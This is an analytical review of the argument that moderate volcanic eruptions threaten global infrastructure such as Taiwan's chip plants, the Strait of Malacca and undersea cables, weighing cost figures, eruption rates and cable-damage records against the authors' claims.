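# Moderate Volcanic Eruptions as a Global Catastrophic Risk: The Argument of Mani, Tzachor and Cole

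## The claim that moderate eruptions can cause global catastrophe

Research on how a volcanic eruption could harm people worldwide has concentrated on the largest explosions, which are the rarest and can alter the world's climate for years. Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021), in *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, argued that much smaller eruptions could also cause worldwide harm, because shipping lanes, data cables, air routes and factories that the whole world depends on now lie within reach of active volcanoes. Lara Mani worked at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Asaf Tzachor at the Interdisciplinary Center in Herzliya, Israel, and Paul Cole at the University of Plymouth.

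The text is a five-page Comment, a type of opinion piece, in *Nature Communications*. Mani and colleagues present no new model and give no probabilities, and they take their dollar figures from other people's reports. Their case therefore rests on an argument, supported by a diagram, a map and some examples.

### Eruption sizes and how often they occur

Volcanologists grade explosive eruptions from 0 to 8 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI). The grade depends on how much material comes out and how high the eruption column rises, according to the National Park Service's *Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI)*. Each step from VEI 2 upward means about ten times more material, and a VEI 8 eruption, or super-eruption, ejects more than 1,000 cubic kilometres. A moderate eruption here means one of VEI 3 to 6, which Mani and colleagues call "lower-magnitude".

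The US Geological Survey's *VHP Photo Glossary* rates Mount St Helens (1980) at VEI 5, Pinatubo (1991) at 5 to 6, Tambora (1815) at 7 and the Yellowstone eruption of about 600,000 years ago at 8. Mani and colleagues rate Pinatubo at 6.

Two studies give useful estimates of how often eruptions occur. Papale (2018), in *Global time-size distribution of volcanic eruptions on Earth*, combined two global databases and calculated the average time between eruptions at each VEI level, using the period for which the record appears complete. Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, used magnitude, a related scale based on erupted mass (the base-10 logarithm of the mass in kilograms, minus 7), and estimated the average wait for an eruption of a given magnitude or more.

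| VEI or magnitude | Material ejected, at least | Example | Years between eruptions, Papale | Years to wait for this size or more, Rougier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 km³ | Eyjafjallajökull, Iceland, 2010 | 1.8 | – |
| 5 | 1 km³ | Mount St Helens, United States, 1980 | 14 | 14 |
| 6 | 10 km³ | Pinatubo, Philippines, 1991 | 72 | 110 |
| 7 | 100 km³ | Tambora, Indonesia, 1815 | 2,800 | 1,200 |
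| 8 | 1,000 km³ | Yellowstone, United States, about 600,000 years ago | 78,000 | 17,000 |

The estimates are fairly close up to VEI 6 and diverge above it. Papale used the databases as they stand, going back more than two million years for super-eruptions. Rougier and colleagues used the last 100,000 years and allowed for large eruptions that nobody has yet identified. Even so, their 95% interval for the return period of a super-eruption runs from 5,200 to 48,000 years, so the estimate is very uncertain. In both models, eruptions worldwide occur at random, so no eruption is ever "overdue".

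"Moderate" covers a wide range of eruptions, so it matters a good deal which end of the range an example comes from. By Papale's rates, a VEI 3 eruption happens somewhere four or five times a year, while a VEI 6 eruption happens roughly once in a lifetime.

Global catastrophic risk also differs from existential risk. A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is the risk of serious harm to human welfare on a global scale, and some authors require the death of at least 10% of humanity. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered. Mani and colleagues write only about global catastrophic risk, which they define as "events that might inflict damage to human welfare on a global-scale", without setting a threshold for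 the damage. If a week of cancelled flights on several continents is enough, their conclusion is already true but not very interesting. They would have to show much more to establish that moderate eruptions can cause a catastrophe in the ordinary sense of the word.

### The argument in four steps

1. Assessments of volcanic risk have assumed that the chance of a global catastrophe rises with the size of the eruption. The route runs through sulphur, cooling and crop failure. Mani and colleagues call this relation "VEI-GCR symmetry".
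2. Globalisation has clustered critical infrastructure (shipping passages, submarine cables, air routes, factories) in places exposed to eruptions of VEI 3 to 6.
3. Damage in such a place can cascade, meaning that the breakdown of one system spreads to others that depend on it.
4. So moderate eruptions belong in assessments of global catastrophic risk. Location and infrastructure have upset the old relation between size and danger and produced "VEI-GCR asymmetry".

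Mani, Tzachor and Cole use Tambora as their example of the old relation between an eruption's size and its harm. The 1815 eruption put a large amount of sulphur into the stratosphere, where it forms a haze that reflects sunlight. Periods of global cooling followed, with frosts across the northern hemisphere and crop failures across Europe. Bigger eruptions can generally release more sulphur into the stratosphere, so size is a sensible guide to this kind of harm, and the authors don't dispute that in the Comment. When CSER announced the paper, Mani called the picture of colossal eruptions "valid".

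Risk analysts usually split risk into the hazard (the damaging event), exposure (what lies in its path) and vulnerability (how easily that is harmed). *Lower magnitude volcanic eruptions as Global Catastrophic Risks* (Mani, Tzachor and Cole, 2022) argues that the usual account of eruptions and climate neglects vulnerability. Chris Newhall, of the Earth Observatory of Singapore, told Eos, a magazine for earth scientists, that most of this vulnerability arose in the late twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Older studies could therefore hardly have included it.

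To find where infrastructure clusters near volcanoes, Mani, Tzachor and Cole began with choke points on shipping routes, added air routes, cables and manufacturing hubs, and looked for active volcanoes nearby. They call the places where these overlap pinch points and name seven, including Taiwan, the Strait of Malacca, the Mediterranean and the Pacific Northwest. They chose the seven by judgement, without a scoring system. This clustering is the easiest of the argument's four steps to accept, since a map is enough to check it.

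How strong the conclusion is depends on how one reads it. The modest reading is that assessments should include moderate eruptions. The bolder one is that moderate eruptions are the likelier route to catastrophe, and Mani took that line in the press release from the University of Cambridge, where she said that "the more probable scenarios involve lower-magnitude eruptions". The bolder reading needs numbers. The yearly chance of a catastrophe from eruptions of a given size is the rate of such eruptions multiplied by the chance that any one of them leads to catastrophe:

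yearly risk = (eruptions per year) × (chance of catastrophe per eruption)

By Papale's rates, VEI 4 eruptions are about 1,500 times as frequent as VEI 7 eruptions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one VEI 7 eruption in ten would cause a global catastrophe. VEI 4 eruptions would then pose the same total danger if only one in 15,000 did so. That such a small fraction would be enough is probably the best argument for the bolder reading. VEI 6 eruptions are about forty times as frequent as VEI 7 eruptions by Papale's rates and about eleven times as frequent by those of Rougier and colleagues, so about one in 400, or one in 110, would have to cause a catastrophe to pose the same total danger.

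Mani and colleagues do not estimate any of these chances. Their two largest loss figures, both in the trillions of dollars, assume VEI 6 eruptions at Merapi in Indonesia and Mount Rainier in Washington State. Eruptions of that size are far rarer at any one volcano than worldwide. It would be a mistake to combine the losses from these VEI 6 eruptions with the frequency of VEI 4 eruptions.

### How a local failure is supposed to spread

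The Comment's main diagram is an event tree, a branching chart of an eruption's consequences. One pathway begins with ash fall, and the other with pyroclastic density currents (fast avalanches of hot gas and rock), lahars (mudflows of volcanic debris) and tsunamis.

Wind spreads the ash from an eruption. The direct effects are that ash in the air closes airspace, while ash on the ground shuts roads, ports and power grids and ruins crops. The secondary effects fall on whoever needed the flights, electricity or harvest. In the authors' Taiwanese scenario, a thick layer of ash closes the Port of Taipei, and a prolonged power failure stops the plants of TSMC, which makes over 90% of the world's most advanced chips. The tertiary effects reach industries elsewhere that buy the chips, and then financial markets. The University of Cambridge describes another pathway, in which lost harvests lead to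 food shortages and then political turmoil.

In the pathway that starts with flows and waves, the first damage is physical. Eruptions can set off submarine landslides and tsunamis, which cut cables on the sea floor. Tsunamis also wreck port facilities and block shipping passages, and lahars can bury structures in valleys far from the summit. The secondary effects are lost communications between countries and delayed or rerouted cargo, which in turn disrupt supply chains and markets that need the cables to trade. Gizmodo's *We're Worried About the Wrong Volcanoes* follows the paper's cascade further, to civil unrest and the fall of governments in the worst-hit regions.

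Each of these steps is plausible on its own, but the whole sequence could still be unlikely. Engineers who use event trees normally assign a probability to every branch and multiply along the path, so five steps with an even chance each have only about a 3% chance of all happening. The Comment's tree gives no probabilities and doesn't specify how long each failure must last to cause the next, so in its present form it is a list of things worth checking. Duration seems crucial here, because a factory with two weeks of parts in stock can keep running through a three-day port closure.

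### Eyjafjallajökull against Pinatubo

Mani and colleagues' main evidence that the old relation no longer holds is a comparison of two eruptions. Eyjafjallajökull, a VEI 4 eruption in April 2010, cost the world economy US$5 billion. Pinatubo, a VEI 6 eruption in 1991 that was about 100 times larger, cost US$374 million, or US$740 million in 2021 prices. They call Eyjafjallajökull the most costly eruption ever recorded and attribute the difference to the trade and transport networks in its path, but the cost figures for the two eruptions measure different things.

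The US$5 billion figure is an estimate of lost world output from *The Economic Impacts of Air Travel Restrictions Due to Volcanic Ash* (Oxford Economics, 2010), a report commissioned by the aircraft maker Airbus. European airspace had over 100,000 fewer flights between 15 and 21 April than in the previous week, a fall of 53%. Oxford Economics put the loss at US$4.7 billion: about 2.4 billion from air transport, its suppliers and their employees' spending, 1.8 billion from hotels and other businesses at travellers' destinations, and 0.5 billion from work that stranded people did not do. The calculation subtracts postponed trips and the money people spent while stranded. A further 5% for later cancellations brings the total to US$5.0 billion up to 24 May. About 44% of the first week's loss fell outside Europe, which supports Mani, Tzachor and Cole's point that the effects were global.

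The US$374 million comes from Mercado, Lacsamana and Pineda, in *Socioeconomic Impacts of the Mount Pinatubo Eruption*, three economic planners in the Philippine government. It covers damage to crops, infrastructure and property in Central Luzon, the region around the volcano, in 1991 alone. The same paper lists more costs for 1991 and 1992:

- US$69 million of further damage in 1992
- about US$18 million of lost business over the two years
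- US$93 million for the care of evacuees
- US$154 million for dikes and dams against lahars

Together with the original figure, these come to about US$708 million. This total still excludes the heavy damage to American military bases, any loss of flights or trade abroad, and any effect of the eruption's sulphur on harvests elsewhere.

So Mani and colleagues compare a worldwide loss of output with something close to the cost of repairs in one region. Inflation also distorts the comparison. The University of Cambridge's press release says that Pinatubo did "less than a fifth" of Eyjafjallajökull's damage, apparently by comparing 2021 dollars with 2010 dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 60% between 1991 and 2010, so Pinatubo's US$374 million becomes about 600 million in 2010 dollars, and the broader total about 1.1 billion. The unadjusted figures make Eyjafjallajökull thirteen times as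 costly as Pinatubo. In 2010 dollars it was about eight times as costly, or between four and five times if Pinatubo's extra costs are included.

It might be fairer to ask what Pinatubo would cost in a world as crowded as that of 2010. According to the Inquirer's *PH warned of $2-B loss from a deadly volcanic eruption*, the reinsurance company Swiss Re estimated that a repeat of the 1991 eruption would cost about US$2 billion, adjusted for inflation to 2015 and for population growth. On that estimate, the gap is less than three to one.

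Eyjafjallajökull, the smaller eruption, still cost more in every comparison. This is good evidence that size alone is a poor guide to economic loss, although losses abroad are missing from the figures, which leaves some doubt about which eruption cost more and a lot about the ratio. But the Comment defines a global catastrophic risk in terms of human welfare, and dollar losses give little weight to harm to poor people, who own little that is expensive. Pinatubo was worse for human welfare. Eyjafjallajökull killed nobody, while Pinatubo destroyed homes or livelihoods in 364 villages where 2.1 million people lived, and destroyed or damaged more than 80,000 houses. Mercado and colleagues report that 7 in every 10,000 evacuees died each week during 1991, with rates reaching 26 in every 10,000 among the Aeta, an indigenous minority.

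Five billion dollars is also only 0.0075% of world output in 2010, or about forty minutes of production. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*, which carries World Bank data, gives that year's output as US$66.5 trillion.

The 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull disrupted aviation, and within a week the disruption had spread to manufacturing and farming on other continents, much as the event tree describes. BMW and Nissan suspended production at plants in Germany, the United States and Japan because they lacked air-freighted parts such as pressure sensors. Korean exporters lost an estimated US$112 million in four days, with makers of phones and semiconductors hit hardest, and flower and vegetable growers in Kenya temporarily laid off thousands of workers. The disruption spread no further. Flights resumed, and Oxford Economics expected no significant loss at the car plants. This small eruption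 had global effects, but they fell short of a global catastrophe, and Mani, Tzachor and Cole have no example of a moderate eruption that caused one.

### What the authors recommend

Mani and colleagues ask volcanologists to build this kind of risk into their assessments. They suggest systems mapping, which charts how systems depend on one another, horizon scanning, which is an organised search for emerging threats, and more use of event trees. All this work would draw on expert elicitation, the structured collection of specialists' judgements, and would involve civil engineers and economists as well as earth scientists. They think the same approach would suit earthquakes, floods and storms. These proposals are sensible, and in making them Mani and colleagues in effect admit that the quantities their argument needs are still unknown. We would learn more from the event tree if an expert panel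 put even rough probabilities on one of its branches.

The Comment ends with a claim about tractability, meaning how much good an effort could do. Mani, Tzachor and Cole write that for super-eruptions "we have little opportunity for prevention", whereas societies can make their infrastructure less fragile and less exposed. This contrast is a bit unfair, because nobody can prevent a VEI 4 eruption either. In both cases people can change only their exposure and vulnerability, and for the largest eruptions that could mean better monitoring and food reserves. Mani seems to agree. She and Mike Cassidy later wrote about massive eruptions in *Nature*, and CSER reports that they called the lack of government investment in monitoring and responding to volcanic disasters "reckless".

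A better case for tractability than the one Mani and colleagues make is that a second cable route or a larger stock of parts helps against any interruption, whatever its cause. In March 2021, for example, a grounded container ship closed the Suez Canal for six days. Spending on spare capacity could therefore pay for itself even if moderate eruptions contributed very little to global catastrophic risk. However, Mani and colleagues do not estimate the cost of any such measure, and companies cut their stocks because holding them is expensive.

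## The seven places where volcanoes sit close to vital infrastructure

Mani and colleagues picked the pinch points where they "perceive the highest levels of criticality" in nearby systems, such as a busy shipping passage that vessels cannot easily avoid. Their stated criterion covers only infrastructure, not how often the volcanoes erupt, so the list includes both Iceland, where volcanoes erupted explosively in 2010 and 2011, and a Taiwanese group with no eruption in recorded history. Wheeling points out in *The understudied risks of low-magnitude eruptions* that four of the seven places lie in one corridor from Southeast Asia through the South China Sea. Mani told her this was because infrastructure is built where people live.

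A list made by judgement can also leave out places that belong on it. The Comment does not mention Anak Krakatau, a volcano in the Sunda Strait between Java and Sumatra. When it erupted in September 2026, Jakarta's main airport cancelled all its flights, according to the Taipei Times' *Indonesia cancels flights at airports as volcano erupts* (2026). *Liberty Times* (自由時報, 2026) reported eight closed airports and about 170,000 stranded travellers. The Sunda Strait is also one of the detours for ships that cannot use the Strait of Malacca. Much larger eruptions are possible there. The Geological Survey of Japan rates the 1883 eruption of Krakatau, on the same site, at VEI 6.

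The last column of the table roughly groups the seven places by how often each area has eruptions of VEI 3 or more. "Frequent" means at least two since 1990, "occasional" means at least one in the past century, and "rare" means none in the past century.

| Place | Volcanoes named | Danger | Main figure in the Comment | Moderate eruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic | Katla, Hekla, Grímsvötn | Ash on air routes | Over 3 million seats a year between London and New York | Frequent |
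| Strait of Malacca | Sinabung, Toba, Merapi | Ash on air and sea routes | 40% of global trade | Frequent |
| Luzon Strait | Mayon, Pinatubo, Babuyan Claro, Taal | Ash, submarine landslides and tsunamis that cut cables and stop ships | At least 17 cables | Frequent |
| Mediterranean | Santorini, Vesuvius, Campi Flegrei | Tsunamis on cables and ports, ash in European airspace | US$6–10 billion a week for a closed Suez Canal | Occasional |
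| Pacific Northwest | Rainier, Glacier Peak, Baker | Lahars and ash on ports and airports | 2.5% of US traffic | Occasional |
| Chinese–Korean border | Paektu | Ash on air routes and shipping | None | Rare |
| Taiwan | Tatun Volcanic Group | Ash on transport and the power grid | Over 90% of the most advanced chips | Rare |

### Iceland, Indonesia and the Philippines

Iceland has the clearest record of actual disruption. Mani and colleagues list Katla (1918), Hekla (1947) and Grímsvötn (2011), and Eyjafjallajökull (2010) makes four explosive eruptions in under a century. They don't present their list as complete. Grímsvötn erupted thirteen months after Eyjafjallajökull and disrupted far fewer flights, although the Geological Survey of Japan rates it at VEI 4, the same grade as Eyjafjallajökull. Disruption evidently depends on the wind, the kind of ash and the rules for flying near it, as well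 as on the eruption's size and location.

Mani and colleagues say that 40% of global trade passes through the Strait of Malacca, between Malaysia and the Indonesian island of Sumatra, citing a 2017 report on food trade by Chatham House, a British policy institute. This is the most striking figure given for any of the seven places, and the least reliable. Ships carry roughly four-fifths of world trade by volume, so the strait would have to carry about half of all seaborne trade, which is hard to believe. The usual estimate is about a quarter of traded goods. That is enough to put Malacca on any list of choke points, but the Comment's figure probably overstates the strait's share by more than half. *Global Catastrophic Risk From Low Magnitude Volcanic Eruptions* (Mani, Tzachor and Cole, 2024), a reprint of the Comment, leaves the figure unchanged.

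The link between these volcanoes and the shipping is also weak. Sinabung is less than 100 kilometres from the strait, but Merapi, in Central Java, is about 1,200 kilometres from Singapore. Toba is famous for a super-eruption about 74,000 years ago, which makes it an odd example in an argument about moderate ones. Ash stops aircraft much more readily than ships, so the argument is stronger for aviation. The route between Kuala Lumpur and Singapore alone had over 5.5 million seats a year, and the modelled losses for Merapi come only from closed airspace. Moderate eruptions are common in Indonesia, where Merapi in 2010 and Kelud, also on Java, in 2014 both reached VEI 4.

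Distance also matters in the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. The Philippine volcanoes are very active, and the website Philippines123 lists 39 recorded eruptions for Taal alone. However, Taal, Pinatubo and Mayon are all hundreds of kilometres south of the strait. Their ash could reach it, but they could hardly set off a landslide on its sea floor. Of the volcanoes that Mani and colleagues name, only Babuyan Claro is in the strait itself, although they also mention unnamed submarine volcanoes. Their evidence that the cables are fragile is an earthquake that cut nine of them in 2006. This is good evidence of fragility, but neither the earthquake nor Taal's eruption record establishes how often an eruption would break the cables.

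### The Mediterranean, the Pacific Northwest and Paektu

In the Mediterranean, the main fear is that a volcano such as Santorini, in Greece, could cause a tsunami that disrupts shipping as far away as the Suez Canal. Mani and colleagues cite the Minoan eruption of Santorini as the precedent and date it to 3500 BCE. The usual date is around 1600 BCE, so they may have meant 3,500 years ago. The 2024 reprint has the same error. The eruption's size is a bigger problem for their argument. Estimates put it near the boundary between VEI 6 and VEI 7, at the top of the moderate range or above it, so it is weak evidence of what a VEI 4 eruption would do to the Suez Canal, some 850 kilometres away.

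The other two volcanoes named, Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei, are near Naples. Vesuvius reached VEI 5 in 79 CE, by the Japanese survey's rating, and last erupted in 1944. The ground at Campi Flegrei has been rising since 2005. Thousands of people also left Santorini in early 2025 during a swarm of earthquakes. Unrest like this often ends without an eruption, but it makes the Mediterranean a more pressing case than its recent eruption record suggests.

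The main danger at Mount Rainier and its neighbours in Washington State is that an eruption can melt their glaciers and send lahars down the valleys towards the coast. About 5,600 years ago, the Osceola mudflow travelled over 60 miles (about 100 kilometres) from Rainier to the site of today's Port of Tacoma on Puget Sound. The Comment places that port in Seattle, but Tacoma is a separate city some 40 kilometres to the south. Because lahars follow valleys, a flow that reaches one city may not reach the other. Mani and colleagues say that a similar flow, with ash, would close airports and seaports that handle 2.5% of US traffic. That would be a serious regional disaster, but 2.5% of US traffic is a small share for a supposed global choke point. The modelled losses for Rainier depend on ash closing airspace over a far larger area.

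Mount Paektu, on the border between China and North Korea, is best known for an eruption in 946 CE that Mani and colleagues put at VEI 7, above the moderate range. They argue that an eruption of VEI 4 to 6 could disrupt shipping in the Sea of Japan and flights from Seoul to Osaka and Tokyo, some of the world's busiest air routes. But Paektu is about 500 kilometres north of Seoul, and the ash of 946 drifted east as far as Hokkaido, well to the north of those routes. Ash from a moderate eruption would close them only if the wind blew from the north or north-west. Mani and colleagues name no eruption after 946 and give neither an eruption rate nor an estimate of the wind, so their case for Paektu is the weakest of the seven.

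### Taiwan

Taiwan's exposed industry matters most to the rest of the world. The Comment's 2021 claim that TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced chips still holds. *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) gives the same share and notes that phones, artificial intelligence and military systems all need these chips. TSMC's share of the whole contract chipmaking market, in which manufacturers produce chips for other companies, is lower but growing. It reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026).

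It is much less certain whether the nearby volcanoes are dangerous. The Tatun Volcanic Group consists of about 20 volcanoes, and its highest peak is less than 15 kilometres from the centre of Taipei. Geologists long thought the group extinct, because their dating put its last eruptions about 200,000 years ago and nobody had recorded one since. The lack of recorded eruptions is weak evidence, as Taiwan's written history goes back only to the seventeenth century. According to *Active Volcanism Revealed from a Seismicity Conduit* (Pu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), the Comment's source on Tatun, a volcano is commonly called active if it has erupted in the past 10,000 years or so or has a magma chamber underneath.

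Tatun passes the first test. *Deposits, character and timing of recent eruptions and gravitational collapses* (Belousov, Belousova and colleagues, 2010) used radiocarbon to date volcanic debris and found that magma erupted between 23,000 and 13,000 years ago. It also found that Mount Cising, the highest peak, had a steam-driven explosion about 6,000 years ago, the last eruption with good support. VolcanoDB's *Tatun Volcanic Group* lists a later eruption in 648 CE, which matches an age of about 1,370 years from crystals in a lava dome. But nobody has reproduced that result, and *Volcanic activity around Taipei, Taiwan* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2024) calls it controversial.

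Whether Tatun meets the second test is still disputed. Gases from its vents appear to come partly from magma, and small earthquakes beneath it resemble those under active volcanoes. Lin (2016), in *Evidence for a magma reservoir beneath the Taipei metropolis of Taiwan*, inferred a deep, partly molten reservoir of perhaps 350 cubic kilometres from the way earthquake waves slow down or disappear under Taipei. A later study with more instruments, *Dense seismic arrays deny a massive magma chamber beneath the Taipei metropolis*, rejected a chamber of that size. A smaller body of magma could still feed a moderate eruption.

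The next eruption might well produce slow-moving lava rather than a large explosion. Belousov and colleagues found that Tatun's recent activity consisted mainly of thick lava flows, which advanced at between half a metre and six metres an hour, and that explosions account for no more than a few per cent of all the magma erupted. They also found traces of at least four explosive eruptions with tall ash columns at Mount Cising, and they put the largest explosions at VEI 4. The eruption in the Comment's scenario is therefore possible, but at the upper end of what Tatun is known to have produced.

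Drill cores from the Taipei Basin contain layers that look like Tatun ash, all less than 20,000 years old and about 3,000 years apart. Chang and colleagues note that they may not be Tatun ash. If they are, the chance of such an eruption is very roughly 1 in 3,000 each year, or 3% in a century. Only some of these eruptions would bury Taipei in ash.

Most of TSMC's advanced production is also far from the volcano. In a straight line, Tatun is about 70 kilometres from the company's plants in Hsinchu, 140 from those in Taichung, 265 from Tainan and 300 from Kaohsiung. Tainan had 58% of Taiwan's capacity for advanced logic chips in 2024, according to TechInsights' *Taiwan Earthquake Expected to Have a Short-Term Impact*. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* lists Hsinchu and Kaohsiung as the sites that make the newest generation of chips. Thick ash on Taipei could therefore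 leave most of the plants untouched, and the eruption would then affect them only by disrupting transport or electricity.

Wheeling reports that closing the Port of Taipei could isolate TSMC. This seems overstated, because Taiwan has other large ports, including Kaohsiung, and finished chips mostly leave by air. The airports may matter more. Chang and colleagues expect even a small steam-driven eruption, like the one at Japan's Mount Ontake in 2014, to shut both of northern Taiwan's airports, Songshan and Taoyuan.

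Damage to the electricity grid is more worrying. Ash sticks to the insulators on high-voltage lines and, when damp, conducts current and short-circuits them. Chang and colleagues write that companies then have to replace most of the affected insulators, which takes weeks to months depending on how well they have prepared. The researchers add that nobody had previously assessed Tatun for cascading effects, so it is unknown how much of the grid would fail or whether the southern plants would lose power.

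Mani's claim to Wheeling that "no one has ever thought about what [TSMC is] vulnerable to" was too strong, at least for earthquakes, which Taiwanese chipmakers have always had to plan for. By 2024 TSMC's annual report also listed volcanic eruptions among the disasters that could disrupt its work.

Recent earthquakes have tested that planning. After the earthquake on 3 April 2024, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, TSMC had over 70% of its equipment running again within ten hours, and over 80% at newer plants such as Fab 18 in Tainan, which was also further from the epicentre. *TSMC to recognize earthquake damage losses of NT$3 billion in 2Q24* (Chen and Lin, 2024) put the cost after insurance at about US$92 million. A magnitude 6.4 earthquake on 21 January 2025 ruined more wafers, the discs from which chips are cut, but normal production resumed within a few days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC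 Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025). The loss of NT$5.3 billion was little more than half a day's revenue, based on the company's January sales (TSMC, 2025). TSMC evacuated a few Hsinchu plants after a magnitude 7.0 earthquake on 27 December 2025, and production was almost back to full two days later, according to TrendForce's *7.0 Quake Hits* (2025).

These recoveries are evidence that a shock to TSMC need not cause a long stoppage. They are weaker evidence about how it would cope with ash, because the Comment's scenario depends on a prolonged power failure and neither earthquake caused one. Chen and Lin report that the plants never lost power in April 2024, and TSMC described power and water as normal after the January 2025 earthquake.

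## Whether a local failure would become a global catastrophe

If an eruption closed a strait or cut a bundle of cables, the damage would still have to spread far to become a global catastrophe, and the rest of Mani, Tzachor and Cole's argument depends on its doing so. No moderate eruption has yet shut a major pinch point for long, so the best evidence comes from eruptions that cut cables in less busy places, shipping routes that closed for other reasons, and economic models.

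### Eruptions and undersea cables

Undersea cables carry nearly all data traffic between continents. In *Volcanic eruptions and the global subsea telecommunications network*, Clare, Yeo and colleagues (2025) compiled the first global record of volcanic damage to these cables. They collected the times and places of cable breaks from cable owners, an industry database and historical accounts, and matched them to the course of each eruption. They also searched a global catalogue for large eruptions that left nearby cables intact, because they could not work out how often cables survive from failures alone.

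They found at least 11 eruptions since the 1850s that damaged or disabled a cable connection, or about one every fifteen years. Eight of these disconnected an island or region by knocking out its only cable.

The record supports one important point made by Mani and colleagues, that cable damage does not require a very large eruption. Six of the 11 eruptions were in the moderate range, three were VEI 0, and two have no known grade. No VEI 7 eruption has occurred since people began laying cables, so the largest sizes are untested. Clare and colleagues found no minimum explosivity for damage, and they expect small and moderate eruptions of coastal volcanoes to break cables much more often than the rare VEI 6 ones. Size still affects the cost of repairs. The Hunga eruption of 2022, at VEI 5 to 6, damaged 194 kilometres of cable, compared with about 12 kilometres for a VEI 0 event off Grenada.

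Other findings are evidence against a local failure becoming a global catastrophe. Volcanoes cause less than 1% of cable faults. Fishing gear and ships' anchors cause most of the 150 to 200 faults that need repair each year, and the network keeps working despite them. Eruptions have also disconnected only small places, such as Montserrat and Tonga.

Large eruptions usually do not damage nearby cables. Clare and colleagues counted 18 eruptions of VEI 4 or more within 400 kilometres of a working fibre-optic cable, and only two caused documented damage. The table lists those two and some of the others, mostly at volcanoes in or near the seven pinch points.

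| Eruption | VEI | Distance to nearest cable | Documented damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Soufrière, St Vincent, 2021 | 4 | 12 km | Yes |
| Hunga, Tonga, 2022 | 5–6 | 12 km | Yes |
| Taal, Philippines, 2020 | 4 | 42 km | No |
| Eyjafjallajökull, Iceland, 2010 | 4 | 77 km | No |
| Sinabung, Indonesia, 2013 and 2019 | 4 | 86 km | No |
| Kelud, Indonesia, 2014 | 4 | 138 km | No |
| Grímsvötn, Iceland, 2011 | 4 | 175 km | No |

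The figure "2 of 18" understates the risk to a cable beside a volcano, because it includes eruptions up to 400 kilometres from a cable and most volcanic flows travel a few tens of kilometres at most. Both of the eruptions close to a cable damaged it, and none of the 16 at 42 kilometres or more did. Two cases are very few, and the catalogue misses many underwater eruptions, but the pattern fits Mani and colleagues' view that location matters more than size. It fits their map less well, because several of their volcanoes are far from the straits in question.

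Spare routes also make a great difference. When La Soufrière erupted in 1902, it cut all six telegraph cables to St Vincent. In 2021 it damaged two fibre-optic cables, and operators rerouted traffic through other cables to the south with no noticeable effect. Sturdier construction may help too. Half of Anak Krakatau slid into the sea in 2018 and caused a large tsunami, yet three cables within 15 kilometres survived.

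### Tonga in 2022 and the Luzon Strait in 2006

The eruption of Hunga, a mostly submerged volcano in Tonga, has come closest so far to the cascade in the Comment's event tree. On 15 January 2022, part of the eruption column collapsed into the sea and set off flows of volcanic debris along the sea floor at up to 122 kilometres an hour. These flows broke the cable to Tonga's outer islands and, about an hour later, the country's only international cable. Money sent home from abroad, worth around 40% of Tonga's GDP, stopped arriving, and businesses could no longer make transactions. Satellite links came into use five days later, with less than 1% of normal capacity.

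The international cable took five weeks to repair. Three other cable owners had to contribute spare lengths, and not enough was left for the domestic cable, so the outer islands waited 18 months. The domestic repair took only eight days. Most of the remaining time was spent making a new cable, shipping it and waiting for a repair ship.

A moderate eruption can cut off a whole country and stop much of its economy, and a shortage of spare parts can prolong the failure. But Tonga has only about 100,000 people, and the damage hardly spread beyond it. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which places are most resilient to global catastrophes, attribute the small global effect to Hunga's distance from critical infrastructure. That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves open what would happen if cables failed in a busier place.

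In December 2006 an earthquake set off flows of sediment that broke nine of the 11 cables in the Luzon Strait, in 21 places. Hong Kong's communications capacity fell to 20% of normal, and financial trading in Korea stopped. According to Clare and colleagues, Asia's main financial centre had to rely on a single cable. Eleven ships, or 40% of the world's cable-repair fleet, took seven weeks to repair the cables.

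An eruption in the strait could hardly do much more damage to the cables than this. The breaks caused serious regional disruption, but the world economy still grew strongly in 2007. Businesses rely on the internet far more now, so the same breaks might do more economic damage today. However, Mani and colleagues count at least 17 cables in the strait, so there are also more spare routes, unless one landslide cuts them all.

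### Closed shipping routes

The six-day Suez blockage of March 2021 cost little relative to the world economy. Mani and colleagues cite a cost of US$6–10 billion a week. The world produced nearly US$1.9 trillion of goods and services a week that year, so even the higher figure is about half of one per cent of output. Most of the cost came from delays and diversions.

A much longer disruption of the same route began in 2023, when Houthi rebels in Yemen started attacking ships in the Red Sea, which leads to the canal. Many ships sailed round Africa instead until 2025. Verschuur, Lumma and Hall (2025) report in *Systemic impacts of disruptions at maritime chokepoints* that some factories stopped production and shipping prices rose sharply. Trade between Asia and Europe continued, however.

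Verschuur and colleagues also estimated the yearly risk at 24 narrow passages around the world. For each hazard at each passage, they combined the hazard's probability, its duration, the share of traffic it would stop and the value of the trade. They expect disruption to affect an average of US$192 billion of trade a year, or 0.77% of world trade. The expected economic loss is far lower, at US$10.7 billion a year, because ships can wait or take another route. Higher freight rates add US$3.4 billion or US$7.6 billion (the paper gives both figures).

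This gap between the trade disrupted and the money lost weakens the argument of Mani and colleagues, because their evidence for shipping is largely the amount of traffic that passes through a place. The Strait of Malacca carries about 20% of seaborne trade by value in the Verschuur model, but ships can avoid it with a detour of less than 5,000 kilometres. However, the model's eight hazards include cyclones, earthquakes and piracy but not volcanoes, so Mani and colleagues' complaint that risk analysts overlook moderate eruptions was still partly justified in 2025.

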